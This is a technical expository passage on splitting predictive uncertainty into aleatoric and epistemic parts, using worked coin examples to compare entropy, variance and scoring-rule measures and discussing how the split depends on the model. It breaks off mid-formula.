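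Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, derive both decompositions by giving each forecast a penalty that depends on what happens. The total uncertainty is the smallest average penalty a forecaster can achieve without knowing which theory is true. The aleatoric part is the smallest average penalty with that knowledge, and the epistemic part is the difference. Using the squared error as the penalty gives the variance decomposition, and the smallest average penalty for coin B is 0.25 per flip without the knowledge and 0.09 with it. Using the surprise gives the entropy decomposition, and the corresponding values are 1 and 0.469 bits.

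### More than two classes

Variance is meaningful only if the distances between outcomes are meaningful. If a tumour classifier numbers melanoma 1, lung cancer 2 and lymphoma 3, the variance of those numbers depends on the order of the list. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) points out that the problem remains for ordered grades, such as mild, moderate and severe, because the assumption that they are equally spaced is disputable.

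Sale and colleagues instead turn each class into a separate yes-or-no question, as if it had its own coin. For class $k$, with probability $p_{t,k}$ under theory $t$, the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_k) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[p_{t,k}(1-p_{t,k})\big] + \mathrm{Var}_t(p_{t,k})$$

They then add up the terms over all the classes. Suppose that two equally likely theories both give melanoma a probability of 0.1, but one gives lung cancer 0.8 and lymphoma 0.1, while the other swaps those two:

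| Class | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Lung cancer | 0.2475 | 0.125 | 0.1225 |
| Lymphoma | 0.2475 | 0.125 | 0.1225 |
| Sum | 0.585 | 0.340 | 0.245 |

The theories disagree only about lung cancer and lymphoma, so more examples of melanoma would not help to settle which is right. Sale and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real scan of a patient with several tumours. Their ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was negligible for melanoma and high for the other two classes, so they suggest asking a medical expert to label more cases of those two. A single figure for the whole prediction would not have told them which cases to label. (For a coin, the sum counts heads and tails separately and so doubles every variance in the earlier table.)

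### When variance and entropy disagree

The two methods usually give similar rankings, and *Not Just How Much, But Where* explains why. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) approximates the entropy of each theory's prediction by a quadratic curve around the average prediction. The linear terms cancel when averaged over the theories, which leaves

$$\text{epistemic entropy} \approx \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(p_{t,k})}{\bar p_k}$$

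in bits. The approximation is very close when the theories nearly agree, as for the coin with a 51% or 49% bias. For coin B it gives 0.46 bits instead of 0.53.

The formula also shows one reason why variance and mutual information can disagree. It divides each class's variance by the average probability of the class, so the same gap between theories counts for more when an outcome is rare. For example, one coin may be either fair or two-headed, while another lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time. The theories are 0.5 apart in both cases, so the epistemic variance is 0.0625 for each coin. But the mutual information is 0.311 bits for the first coin and 0.189 for the second. A single tail would prove that the first coin is fair, while no single flip could settle which theory is right about the second. Some critics object that mutual information depends on where the theories lie and not just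 on how far apart they are.

For numerical outcomes, variance and mutual information can give completely different measures of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose that under one theory a bus always comes either one minute early or one minute late, with equal probability. Under a second theory, it is on time with probability 3/4, two minutes early with probability 1/8, and two minutes late with probability 1/8. Both theories have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so the epistemic variance is zero. But they share no possible arrival time, so the next bus will show which theory is right. If the two theories are equally probable beforehand, the mutual information is one bit.

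Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, give this as the reason for preferring mutual information when predictions have several peaks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, works out the opposite case, in which every theory predicts a bell curve of the same width. The mutual information is then at most

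$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{epistemic variance}}{\text{aleatoric variance}}\right)$$

and the two measures respond to the same thing. He expects them to diverge when predictions have several peaks or heavy tails, or when the noise differs greatly between theories.

But entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the possible outcomes are. If two equally likely theories predict with certainty that the bus will be one minute late and two minutes late, respectively, the mutual information is 1 bit and the epistemic variance is 0.25. If the second theory predicted 61 minutes instead, the mutual information would still be 1 bit, but the variance would be 900. A passenger with a connection to catch would probably care more about the variance.

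### Estimating the parts from a sample

For neural networks, engineers estimate the parts from a sample:

1. Draw $M$ theories from the posterior, or train $M$ networks separately and treat them as draws.
2. Ask each one for its probabilities for the same question.
3. Average the probabilities and compute the entropy of the average. This is the total.
4. Compute the entropy of each prediction separately and average the results. This is the aleatoric part.
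5. Subtract the aleatoric part from the total to get the epistemic part.

Suppose that five networks return 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for coin B. The average is 0.58, with an entropy of 0.981 bits, so the epistemic estimate is 0.512 bits, close to the true 0.531. If all five networks learn the same theory, which happens one time in sixteen with independent draws, the estimate is zero. For groups of five, the estimate averages about 0.43 bits, which is too low because small samples tend to understate how much the theories vary.

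The estimate of epistemic uncertainty also has an upper limit. Kirsch describes the estimate as the mutual information between the outcome and the index of a randomly chosen network. A choice among $M$ networks carries at most $\log_2 M$ bits of information, so five networks can never show more than 2.32 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg give a second limit, $\log_2 C$ bits for $C$ classes. For a coin, this is 1 bit, which is lower than the limit for five networks. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, it is almost 10 bits, so five networks would greatly understate the uncertainty if hundreds of plausible theories each favoured a different class.

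For numerical outcomes, each network usually returns a mean and a variance. If three networks forecast temperatures of 18, 20 and 22 degrees, each with a variance of 4, the aleatoric part is 4 and the epistemic part, the variance of the three means, is about 2.67.

Entropy is harder to estimate for numerical outcomes. Depeweg and colleagues sample many outcomes from the network and estimate the entropy from the distances between neighbouring samples, which they note is difficult when the outcome has many dimensions. Guilhoto and colleagues use networks that each predict a mixture of bell curves. The entropy of such a mixture has no exact formula, but upper and lower bounds are easy to compute. They subtract the upper bound on the average entropy within networks from the lower bound on the total entropy. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information, which can be well below the true value.

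Training a language model several times may be too expensive, so Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, apply the variance decomposition to a single trained model. If the model gives an answer probability $p$, the aleatoric part is $p(1-p)$. The epistemic part is based on the gradient, which measures how much $p$ would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. The method assumes that the posterior is equally wide in every direction and that the trained model's answer equals the posterior average. They concede that the second assumption is false in practice. If it held for coin B, the model would answer 0.5, and the formula would assign the whole 0.25 to the aleatoric part before adding anything for the epistemic part.

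In synthetic tests, the epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.99 with those from a slower, more exact method. Results were weaker on real questions. The combined estimate was only moderately good at identifying wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and was near chance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

### Other ways to measure epistemic uncertainty

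Some researchers compare the networks with each other instead of with their average. The expected pairwise KL divergence is the average KL divergence over all pairs of networks, including each network paired with itself. The divergence between coin B's two theories is 2.54 bits, and half of all pairs contain both theories, so the average is 1.27 bits. This is more than the total uncertainty of 1 bit, so the measure isn't a share of the total. It can also be infinite, as for the coin that is either fair or two-headed, because the two-headed theory gives tails a probability of zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both members of a pair with their midpoint, and it never exceeds 1 bit. Its pairwise average for coin B is 0.27 bits. Gillis and Trappenberg say that neither measure is best in every case and that the computation grows with the square of the number of networks.

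A *credal set* is an unweighted set of probability distributions. For coin B it might contain every chance of heads from 0.1 to 0.9, and for coin A only 0.5, so the width of the interval shows the epistemic uncertainty. A credal set suits a forecaster who has no basis for preferring one theory to another and doesn't want to invent weights. But someone has to decide how long the data must contradict a theory before removing it. Gillis and Trappenberg list credal deep ensembles, whose networks output intervals, as better than ordinary ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs with the same amount of computation, though few people have tested them outside a handful of fields.

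A third approach measures how far a new input lies from the training data, usually in the network's internal representation of the input. It needs only one pass through one network, and Gillis and Trappenberg rate the best such methods among the strongest at spotting unfamiliar inputs. But distance doesn't measure disagreement between theories. A fair coin from a country absent from the training data would be far from that data even if every plausible theory gave it a 0.5 chance of heads. Coin B would be close to the training data if it looked like an ordinary coin.

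## Are entropy and mutual information the right measures?

Entropy and mutual information are the usual way to divide uncertainty, but they seem to get the epistemic part backwards in a simple example with two more coins. We know nothing about the bias of the *unknown coin*, so we treat every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The *trick coin* has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. We seem to know less about the unknown coin, but its mutual information is only 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for the trick coin.

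The forecast is 0.5 for both coins, so the total is 1 bit in each case. Either theory of the trick coin predicts the flip with certainty, which leaves no aleatoric part. For the unknown coin, the aleatoric part is the average entropy over all possible biases:

$$\int_0^1 H(p)\,dp = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.721$$

The remaining 0.279 bits are epistemic. Coin B, with 0.531 bits, also scores higher than the unknown coin, even though someone who knows that the bias is 0.9 or 0.1 surely knows more than someone who knows nothing about it.

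### The properties a measure should have

This example is central to the critique by Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, which appeared in its final form in 2023. They list six properties that they think any measure should have:

- Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are never negative.
- Epistemic uncertainty is zero when only one theory is left.
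- Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when every possible forecast is equally likely, as for the unknown coin (the *maximum* property).
- Spreading the theories further apart without changing their average forecast doesn't lower epistemic or total uncertainty. In a strict version, it always raises them (the *spread* property).
- Moving all the theories towards an even forecast, without changing their spread, doesn't lower aleatoric or total uncertainty.
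- Moving all the theories by the same amount leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged (the *shift* property).

They argue that mutual information lacks the maximum, spread and shift properties. The two coins show that it lacks the maximum property.

Mutual information also lacks the shift property, though their example overstates the effect. They compare a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 with one whose range is 0.45 to 0.85, and report epistemic values of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. A direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043. The two coins from the previous section show the effect more clearly. The theories are equally far apart for both coins, but the mutual information is 0.311 bits for one and 0.189 for the other.

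The claim about the spread property appears to be wrong. Spreading the theories doesn't change their average forecast, so total entropy stays the same. But it lowers the theories' average entropy, because the entropy curve bends downwards, so mutual information must rise. The paper's example isn't a pure spread, because the average forecast moves from 0.7 to 0.5, but mutual information still rises, from 0.24 to 0.28 bits. A later paper by Sale and colleagues, with several of the same authors, proves the strict version for entropy measures calculated class by class, which for a coin are twice the usual ones. *Not Just How Much, But Where* and Grünefeld and colleagues nevertheless repeat the original claim. Total entropy does fail the strict version, since it depends only on the average forecast.

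The maximum property also conflicts with the strict spread property. Replacing each possible bias $p$ of the unknown coin with a two-headed coin with probability $p$ and a two-tailed coin with probability $1-p$ produces the trick coin. This keeps the average forecast the same but moves the theories further apart, so a measure with the strict spread property must score the trick coin higher than the unknown coin. Under the maximum property, no coin can score higher than the unknown coin.

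The weaker version of the spread property allows a tie. For example, the width of the range of biases still considered possible is 1 for both coins. But the width ignores the weights on the theories, so no number of flips will reduce it as long as the extreme biases keep any weight.

### What the next flip would teach

Mutual information is the amount we expect to learn about the theory from the next outcome, and the two scores measure this correctly. One flip of the trick coin reveals which theory is true, while one flip of the unknown coin moves the forecast from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves us largely uncertain about its bias. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the numbers are "clearly correct and meaningful", but object that mutual information measures conflict between theories, while people usually take epistemic uncertainty to mean ignorance. They also note that Houlsby and colleagues proposed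 the measure for choosing data to learn about the parameters.

Looking further ahead reverses the order of the two coins. The trick coin has only 1 bit to give, however often somebody flips it. Six flips of the unknown coin give 0.95 bits on average, seven give 1.03 and ten give 1.23. The total keeps growing, eventually by about half a bit each time the number of flips doubles. So there is more to learn about the unknown coin, but it takes longer. (Much of what the later flips reveal is the second or third decimal place of the bias, which hardly affects the forecast.)

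It is also doubtful whether equal weights on all biases represent complete ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the same weights could describe someone who knows that all biases are equally common. If a machine makes coins of every bias in equal numbers, the 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty are a true average over its coins. For someone who knows nothing about the coin, its noise could be anything from 0 to 1 bit, so 0.72 is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Sale and colleagues keep the maximum property on their list but acknowledge that it is controversial in statistics and decision theory.

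### Should the two parts add up?

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty should equal the sum of its epistemic and aleatoric parts. They argue that at the start of learning, ideal measures of total and epistemic uncertainty would both be at their maximum. If the two have the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero for the aleatoric part, even if the coin is fair. At best, the difference would be a lower bound on the real noise and would rise towards it as data came in. They suggest either giving up exact addition or using different scales for the parts.

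The argument depends on the maximum property, so it has little force for anyone who rejects that property. Sale and colleagues defend the sum with their penalty-based definitions, which make the parts add up by construction. But these definitions don't solve another problem that Wimmer and colleagues raise. The aleatoric part is an average over the theories that the learner still considers possible, so it is only an estimate of the noise, and it changes with what the learner knows.

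### Experiments with image classifiers

Wimmer and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice, using ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation. The Laplace approximation trains one network, fits a bell curve around its parameters and draws ten samples from the curve.

They first trained on 1% to 100% of two image collections, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They expected the aleatoric estimate to start low and rise to its true value, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. The fall is less damaging than it sounds. With equal weights on all biases, the exact calculation starts at 0.72 bits for any question with two answers, so the estimate has to fall for pictures with clear labels. It is more worrying that epistemic estimates were mostly low even for networks that had seen little data and classified poorly.

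Wimmer and colleagues then lowered the resolution of the images, in some cases to 3 × 3 pixels. The aleatoric estimates rose, as they should. Wimmer and colleagues had expected at least some increase in the epistemic estimates too, but these mostly stayed very low and nearly constant while accuracy collapsed.

In a third test, networks trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones were shown irregular polygons. Total uncertainty rose with both methods, but the increase was almost all epistemic with the Laplace approximation and partly aleatoric with the ensemble. The Laplace total was also about five times the ensemble's.

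The formula was the same in both cases, so these experiments test how the theories were produced at least as much as they test the measure. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of method can change the results considerably. *Not Just How Much, But Where* similarly reports that, in its tests, the quality of the approximate posterior affected the uncertainty estimates at least as strongly as the choice of measure.

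### Several quantities under two names

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* attributes much of the confusion to researchers using two words for at least seven quantities. The table gives the values of these quantities for coin B before any flips. It assumes that the coin actually lands heads 70% of the time, which contradicts both theories, and that the clerk recording the test results misreports one flip in ten.

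| Name in use | Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Average entropy of the theories held now | 0.469 |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the forecast after unlimited data | 0.469 |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the process that produces the training data | 0.881 |
| Aleatoric | Entropy of the data used for testing | 0.925 |
| Epistemic | Mutual information | 0.531 |
| Epistemic | Drop in the forecast's entropy after unlimited data | 0.531 |
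| Epistemic | Entropy of the weights on the theories | 1 |

Some of the values agree only because coin B's two theories happen to be equally noisy. The entropy of the weights can be especially misleading. If a fair coin comes from one of two mints and nobody knows which, that entropy is 1 bit, but learning which one wouldn't improve forecasts of its flips.

### Mutual information as an estimate of the long run

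*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that mutual information is only an estimate of the drop in entropy after unlimited data.

Suppose that further data will eventually single out one theory, so the entropy of the forecast will settle at that theory's own entropy. Given the theories' current weights, the estimate of this final entropy with the smallest expected squared error is the weighted average of the theories' entropies, which is the aleatoric part. Subtracting it from the current total gives mutual information, so mutual information is the best estimate, by the same criterion, of the long-run drop in entropy.

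Statisticians call such a guess a *Bayes estimator*. It is best only under the model's beliefs, which may be far from the truth. Which guess is best also depends on how we score the error. If we used absolute error instead of squared error, the best guess would be the median, and we would estimate the unknown coin's aleatoric uncertainty as 0.81 bits instead of 0.72.

The next table shows how far off the estimate can be. The forecaster starts with equal weights on all biases, and the coin is in fact either fair or two-headed. For the fair coin, the single flip is a head, and the records of 10 and 100 flips are half heads.

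| Flips seen | Fair coin: estimated drop (bits) | Fair coin: actual drop | Two-headed coin: estimated drop | Two-headed coin: actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 0 | 0.279 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.197 | −0.082 | 0.197 | 0.918 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.414 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.079 |

The negative entry means uncertainty will rise. After one head, the forecast is 2/3, which is overconfident for a fair coin, and further flips will bring it back to 1/2. With the two-headed coin, the estimate after ten heads is about an eighth of the true value.

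*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* simulates a similar case, flips of a fair coin, and a second one, draws from a bell curve whose mean and variance the model has to learn. The simulations use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 data points, and the results are averaged over 50 random repeats. The conditions are very favourable, since the posterior is exact and the true process is among the theories. Even so, the estimate can be poor with little data, because a model that has seen little can't accurately simulate its future data. The error shrinks as data accumulate.

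The paper finds the same weakness in earlier results, including those of Wimmer and colleagues on colour photographs. With small training sets, assuming that all of the uncertainty would disappear would have been more accurate than using mutual information. That assumption is exactly right for the two-headed coin but is the worst possible one for a fair coin.

### Why it still picks useful data

People who use mutual information to choose data usually look only one or a few steps ahead. The same paper proves that mutual information is also a Bayes estimator of how much the next real observation will, on average, reduce the entropy over the parameters. It tends to estimate this short-run gain better than the long-run drop. After one head from a fair coin, mutual information is 0.197 bits, the true expected gain from the next flip is 0.123, and the long-run drop is −0.082. After one head from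 a two-headed coin, mutual information is also 0.197, while the true gain from the next flip is 0.345 and the long-run drop is 0.918.

The error for the next step was also smaller in the paper's simulations. In experiments on choosing training data, selecting by mutual information gave better predictions than selecting by total entropy, even though total entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run drop. The paper doesn't claim that this result holds in every setting, and adds that choosing data to improve particular predictions, instead of the parameters, can work even better. Ranking is also easier than measuring, since an estimate that is too low by the same factor everywhere still puts the candidates in the right order.

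### Variance and other penalties

Label-wise variance, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no outcome, has the shift property because squared distances between theories don't change when they all shift by the same amount. But its epistemic part still lacks the maximum property, since it is 0.083 for the unknown coin and 0.25 for the trick coin. Sale and colleagues state in their theorem that the maximum property holds only for total uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues adopted label-wise variance partly because they thought it avoided all three violations, including this one.

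The shift property is also a drawback when an outcome is rare. Suppose the chance of an accident is 0.1% under one theory and 1.9% under another, and the chance of heads is 49.1% under one theory and 50.9% under another, with the theories in each pair equally likely. The gap is 1.8 percentage points in both cases, so the epistemic variance is the same. But the two accident probabilities differ by a factor of 19, while the two coin probabilities are nearly equal. Mutual information is about 30 times as high for the accident.

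*Not Just How Much, But Where* shows that the variance of a class's probability must shrink towards zero as the class becomes rare, however much the theories' predictions differ. The paper's own measure divides by the average probability to counteract this, which means giving up the shift property. The paper tested the measure on retinal photographs from a pool of 39,970, with a system that could pass uncertain cases to a doctor. When the system used the scores for the severe grades, the risk among the cases it kept was 34.7% lower than with mutual information and 56.2% lower than with variance. Some of the gain over mutual information probably comes from using only the severe grades, not from the division.

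The choice between variance and mutual information matters much less on ordinary benchmarks. Sale and colleagues used ensembles of five networks to detect images from unfamiliar datasets. They scored each measure by the probability that it assigns higher uncertainty to an unfamiliar image than to a familiar one. The two measures' scores differed by at most 0.013 in each of four comparisons.

A more general response is to derive the measure from the penalty for a bad forecast. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) does this for any *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that gives forecasters no reason to misreport their probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) works out the measures for three common penalties and examines which suits which task. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that people facing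 different decisions may need different measures.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) concludes that uncertainty measures need no axioms because they follow from the chosen penalty. On this view, the disagreement between mutual information and variance about rare events is not a contradiction, because the logarithmic penalty behind mutual information becomes very steep as a probability approaches zero and the squared penalty behind variance does not.

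The table below gives the epistemic part for three coins under three penalties. In the last column, the penalty is 1 for a wrong call of the flip and 0 for a correct one.

| Coin | Logarithmic (bits) | Squared | Wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown coin | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| Coin B | 0.531 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Trick coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

No measure derived from a proper scoring rule can rank the unknown coin above the trick coin, because all such measures have at least the weaker spread property. A measure of ignorance in the broad sense must therefore come from outside this family.

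Changing the penalty doesn't solve the small-sample problem either. After ten heads from a two-headed coin, the epistemic variance is 0.006, but the total variance will fall by 0.076 in the long run.

Alamri and colleagues distinguish a third quantity, the gap between the average forecast and the truth, which nobody can calculate from the model alone. They discuss two other 2026 papers that count this gap as epistemic uncertainty and find that the usual estimates hardly respond to it. Alamri and colleagues prefer to treat the gap as a separate check against reality. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but under either definition it is a mistake to conclude from a low epistemic estimate that the forecast is close to the truth.

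Starting from a penalty also requires knowing what the forecast will be used for. A system that answers questions from many people, as Bengio and colleagues intend their Predictor to do, informs many different decisions. Its designers would have to choose one penalty for all of them or give users access to the theories and weights so that each could derive their own measure.

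## Does the dividing line depend on the model?

The figures so far for coin B all assume that the same coin is used for every flip. If somebody swaps the coin between flips, or tells the forecaster more about it, the same uncertainty can change from epistemic to aleatoric or back.

### Three ways to flip coin B

A large bag holds equal numbers of coins that land heads 90% of the time and coins that land heads 10% of the time. Somebody takes one coin from the bag and flips it repeatedly. The coin's bias is unknown but fixed, so each flip is evidence about the next. Before the first flip, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome, of which 0.531 bits are epistemic.

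Suppose somebody returns the coin after every flip and draws another at random. A head shows that the last coin was probably of the 90% kind, but the next coin is still equally likely to be of either kind, so the forecast stays at 0.5. The unknown bias has become noise, and no record of flips could distinguish this procedure from coin A.

Finally, suppose that one kind of coin has a red dot and the other a blue dot, and the forecaster sees the dot before each flip. If the forecaster knows that red means 90%, it can give 0.9 or 0.1 and has only 0.469 bits of uncertainty left per flip. If it doesn't know which colour is which, it has two theories, and every flip helps it choose between them.

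| Procedure | Uncertainty in bits before any flips: total = aleatoric + epistemic | Forecast after one head |
|---|---|---|
| Same coin every time | 1 = 0.469 + 0.531 | 0.82 |
| New coin each time, no dots | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0.5 |
| New coin each time, dots with unknown meaning | 1 = 0.469 + 0.531 | 0.82 if the next dot is the same colour, 0.18 if not |
| New coin each time, dots with known meaning | 0.469 = 0.469 + 0 | 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the dot |

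A forecaster can be wrong about the split by misjudging whether the coin is returned to the bag, because that changes what happens. If the same coin stays in use, somebody who treats it as a new coin each time will forecast 0.5 after a head, when the evidence supports 0.82. Ignoring the dots on redrawn coins causes no such mistake, because the dots only change what the forecaster knows, and half of the flips do land heads. The resulting forecast is correct but less informative than it could be.

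Some cases are in between. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that uncertainty about a coin's bias becomes hard to assess if somebody may replace the coin at any moment. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance before each flip that the coin is replaced with a new draw from the bag. Past flips still help, but even after an endless run of heads, the forecast probability of heads never rises above about 0.855, because no number of flips can establish for certain which kind of coin is in play.

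### The modeller's choice

Engineers had this debate before machine-learning researchers did, though they usually write "aleatory". Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller doesn't foresee one. The label therefore depends on what the modeller thinks can be reduced as well as on the thing being modelled. They find the label useful because it shows which uncertainties further work could reduce.

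They think it matters more that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on each other. Suppose a plant has two safety valves, and heads means that a valve fails. If both valves come from the same batch, which is either bad (90% fail) or good (10% fail), they are like two flips of the same coin. If they come from separate batches, they are like flips of two separately drawn coins.

| | Same batch | Separate batches |
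|---|---|---|
| Chance that both valves fail | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 0.59 | 0.75 |

An engineer who treats the effect of the shared batch as independent noise will underestimate the risk if the second valve is a backup, and overestimate it if the plant needs both valves to work. Uncertainty can also be shared over time. A bridge's unknown strength stays much the same from year to year, like the coin that stays in use, while each year's worst storm is more like a fresh draw. So the modeller can choose which uncertainties to work on, but not whether the valves share a batch.

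Earthquake engineers explicitly recognize that the dividing line depends on the model. According to *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, aleatory variability comes from effects the model leaves out, so a simpler model has more of it and less epistemic uncertainty. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* describes guidelines from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee that still require analysts to treat the two separately and show users the epistemic part in full.

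Even an uncertainty that everybody calls aleatory usually has an epistemic component. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of wind loads on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, and more records improve the estimate.

### Inputs, theories and data

Hüllermeier and Waegeman define both kinds of uncertainty relative to a setting with four parts: the inputs, the possible outcomes, the theories, and the process that generates the data. Changing the setting can turn one kind into the other. In their example of changing the inputs, two classes overlap when the learner has one feature and separate completely when it has a second. They add that an extra feature generally reduces aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder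 to fit. The coins with unexplained dots are a small example. The dots move 0.531 bits from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part, and removing those bits then takes coin flips.

Changing the set of theories a model considers can also change its epistemic uncertainty, even if the data stay the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider a learner that assumes all positive examples lie inside some rectangle and all negative ones outside it. If the rectangle's sides must be parallel to the axes, the examples determine the labels of two of three new points. If the rectangle may also be tilted, they determine none. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states the general rule that a larger set of theories means more epistemic uncertainty, which takes more data to resolve.

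The rule holds for the amount of data required, but not always for mutual information. The unknown coin, which could have any bias, has lower mutual information than coin B.

A learner may also have the right inputs and the wrong theories. Suppose that it sees the dots, but all its theories ignore them. Its uncertainty about redrawn coins will remain at 1 bit however much data it gets, although 0.469 bits is possible. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, show that researchers disagree about where this extra uncertainty belongs. Those who define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best available theory leaves over count it as aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic, because a better set of theories would remove it. (A learner whose theories all omit the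 truth has worse problems than labelling.)

Leaving something out of a model doesn't always increase its measured uncertainty. Fauriat (2026) argues in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, whose prose he says a language model generated, that whatever an analysis leaves out is absent from its error bars rather than widening them. That is too strong for the dots on redrawn coins, where a forecaster who doesn't record them has 1 bit of uncertainty instead of 0.469. But it is right if every coin in the data had a red dot. The forecaster would then have learned a 0.9 chance of heads, with 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and would give the same confident forecast for the first blue coin, whose true chance of heads is 0.1.

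### Chance as a summary of judgements

Subjectivists hold that every probability, including those inside a theory, is somebody's degree of belief. *It's all in your head* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning arguments, defends this view and uses a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti to explain what chance means under it.

The theorem starts from a judgement that the order of the flips doesn't matter, so that "heads, tails" is exactly as probable as "tails, heads", and so on for longer records. Statisticians call such flips *exchangeable*. If somebody makes this judgement about a series that could continue forever, their probability for any particular record with $k$ heads in $n$ flips must have the form

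$$P(\text{record}) = \int_0^1 p^k (1-p)^{n-k}\, d\mu(p)$$

where $\mu$ is a set of weights on the possible values of $p$. In other words, they forecast exactly as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias $p$ and they had a prior over it. They need not believe that the coin has any such property. For coin B, their probabilities would be 0.41 for two heads, 0.41 for two tails, and 0.09 for each of the mixed records, and these figures come from putting half of $\mu$ on 0.9 and half on 0.1.

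This lets subjectivists keep the distinction without objective chance. The spread of $\mu$ is the epistemic part, and the randomness at each value of $p$ is the aleatoric part. The forecasts for the infinite sequence determine $\mu$ uniquely, so two people who agree on all of them must also agree on the split.

*The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* objects to the Bayesian claim that a single probability distribution can represent any kind of uncertainty, and argues that the dominance of probability theory has blurred the line between variability and lack of information. The objection is fair for a distribution over one flip, which is the same for coins A and B, but much weaker for a distribution over a whole series of flips, which differs between them.

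The theorem applies only to a series that could go on indefinitely. If somebody draws both balls without replacement from a bag holding one red and one black, the two orders are equally probable, but no set of weights on biases can rule out both two reds and two blacks. The judgement about order also depends on what the forecaster can see. A forecaster who sees the dots and knows that they may matter will not treat flips of a red coin and a blue coin as interchangeable, so the weights $\mu$ must cover pairs of biases, with one bias for each colour.

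### Chance as a fact about the world

Others think that some chances are part of the world, regardless of what anyone believes or includes in a model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies this view to a fair coin, claiming that no additional context or training data would improve on a 50% forecast. That is true if the context contains only past flips. But a determinist would say that a complete description of the toss is enough to predict the result, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman allow for this by making an exception for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of everything.

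*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) remarks that aleatoric uncertainty doesn't exist if the universe is deterministic and the choice of features counts as part of the choice of theories. In practice, some uncertainty always remains because nobody can measure every object in the universe. The remark leaves open whether aleatoric uncertainty should be absolute or relative to the chosen features.

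Quantum physics provides the best case for a dividing line that doesn't depend on the model. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, accept that the split depends on the model for things like dice, which are predictable given enough microscopic detail. But in standard quantum mechanics, radioactive decay is random as a matter of physical law, and no wider set of theories makes it predictable. They conclude that "aleatoric" covers two kinds of uncertainty, one that a particular model can't reduce and one that nothing can, although both behave the same way in the usual calculations.

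Even when chance is objective, the dividing line can differ between models. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of two isotopes, and an atom has a 90% chance of decaying within an hour if it is one isotope and a 10% chance if it is the other. Someone who picks an atom at random has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will decay within the hour. Identifying the isotope reduces this to 0.469 bits, and according to standard quantum mechanics no further reduction is possible. The aleatoric part therefore can't be lower than 0.469 bits, but a model that doesn't distinguish the isotopes will count the full 1 bit as aleatoric.

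### What "reducible" requires

If epistemic uncertainty is the part that can be reduced, we need to know what could reduce it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that this question has a definite answer only after we specify a loss function (the penalty for a bad forecast), a learning method (how data is turned into forecasts), and a policy for gathering data.

Let $h(p)$ be the smallest loss that a forecaster with beliefs $p$ expects, $p_n$ the forecast after the $n$ observations so far, and $p_\infty$ the forecast that the learning method would reach after unlimited further data under the policy. Then

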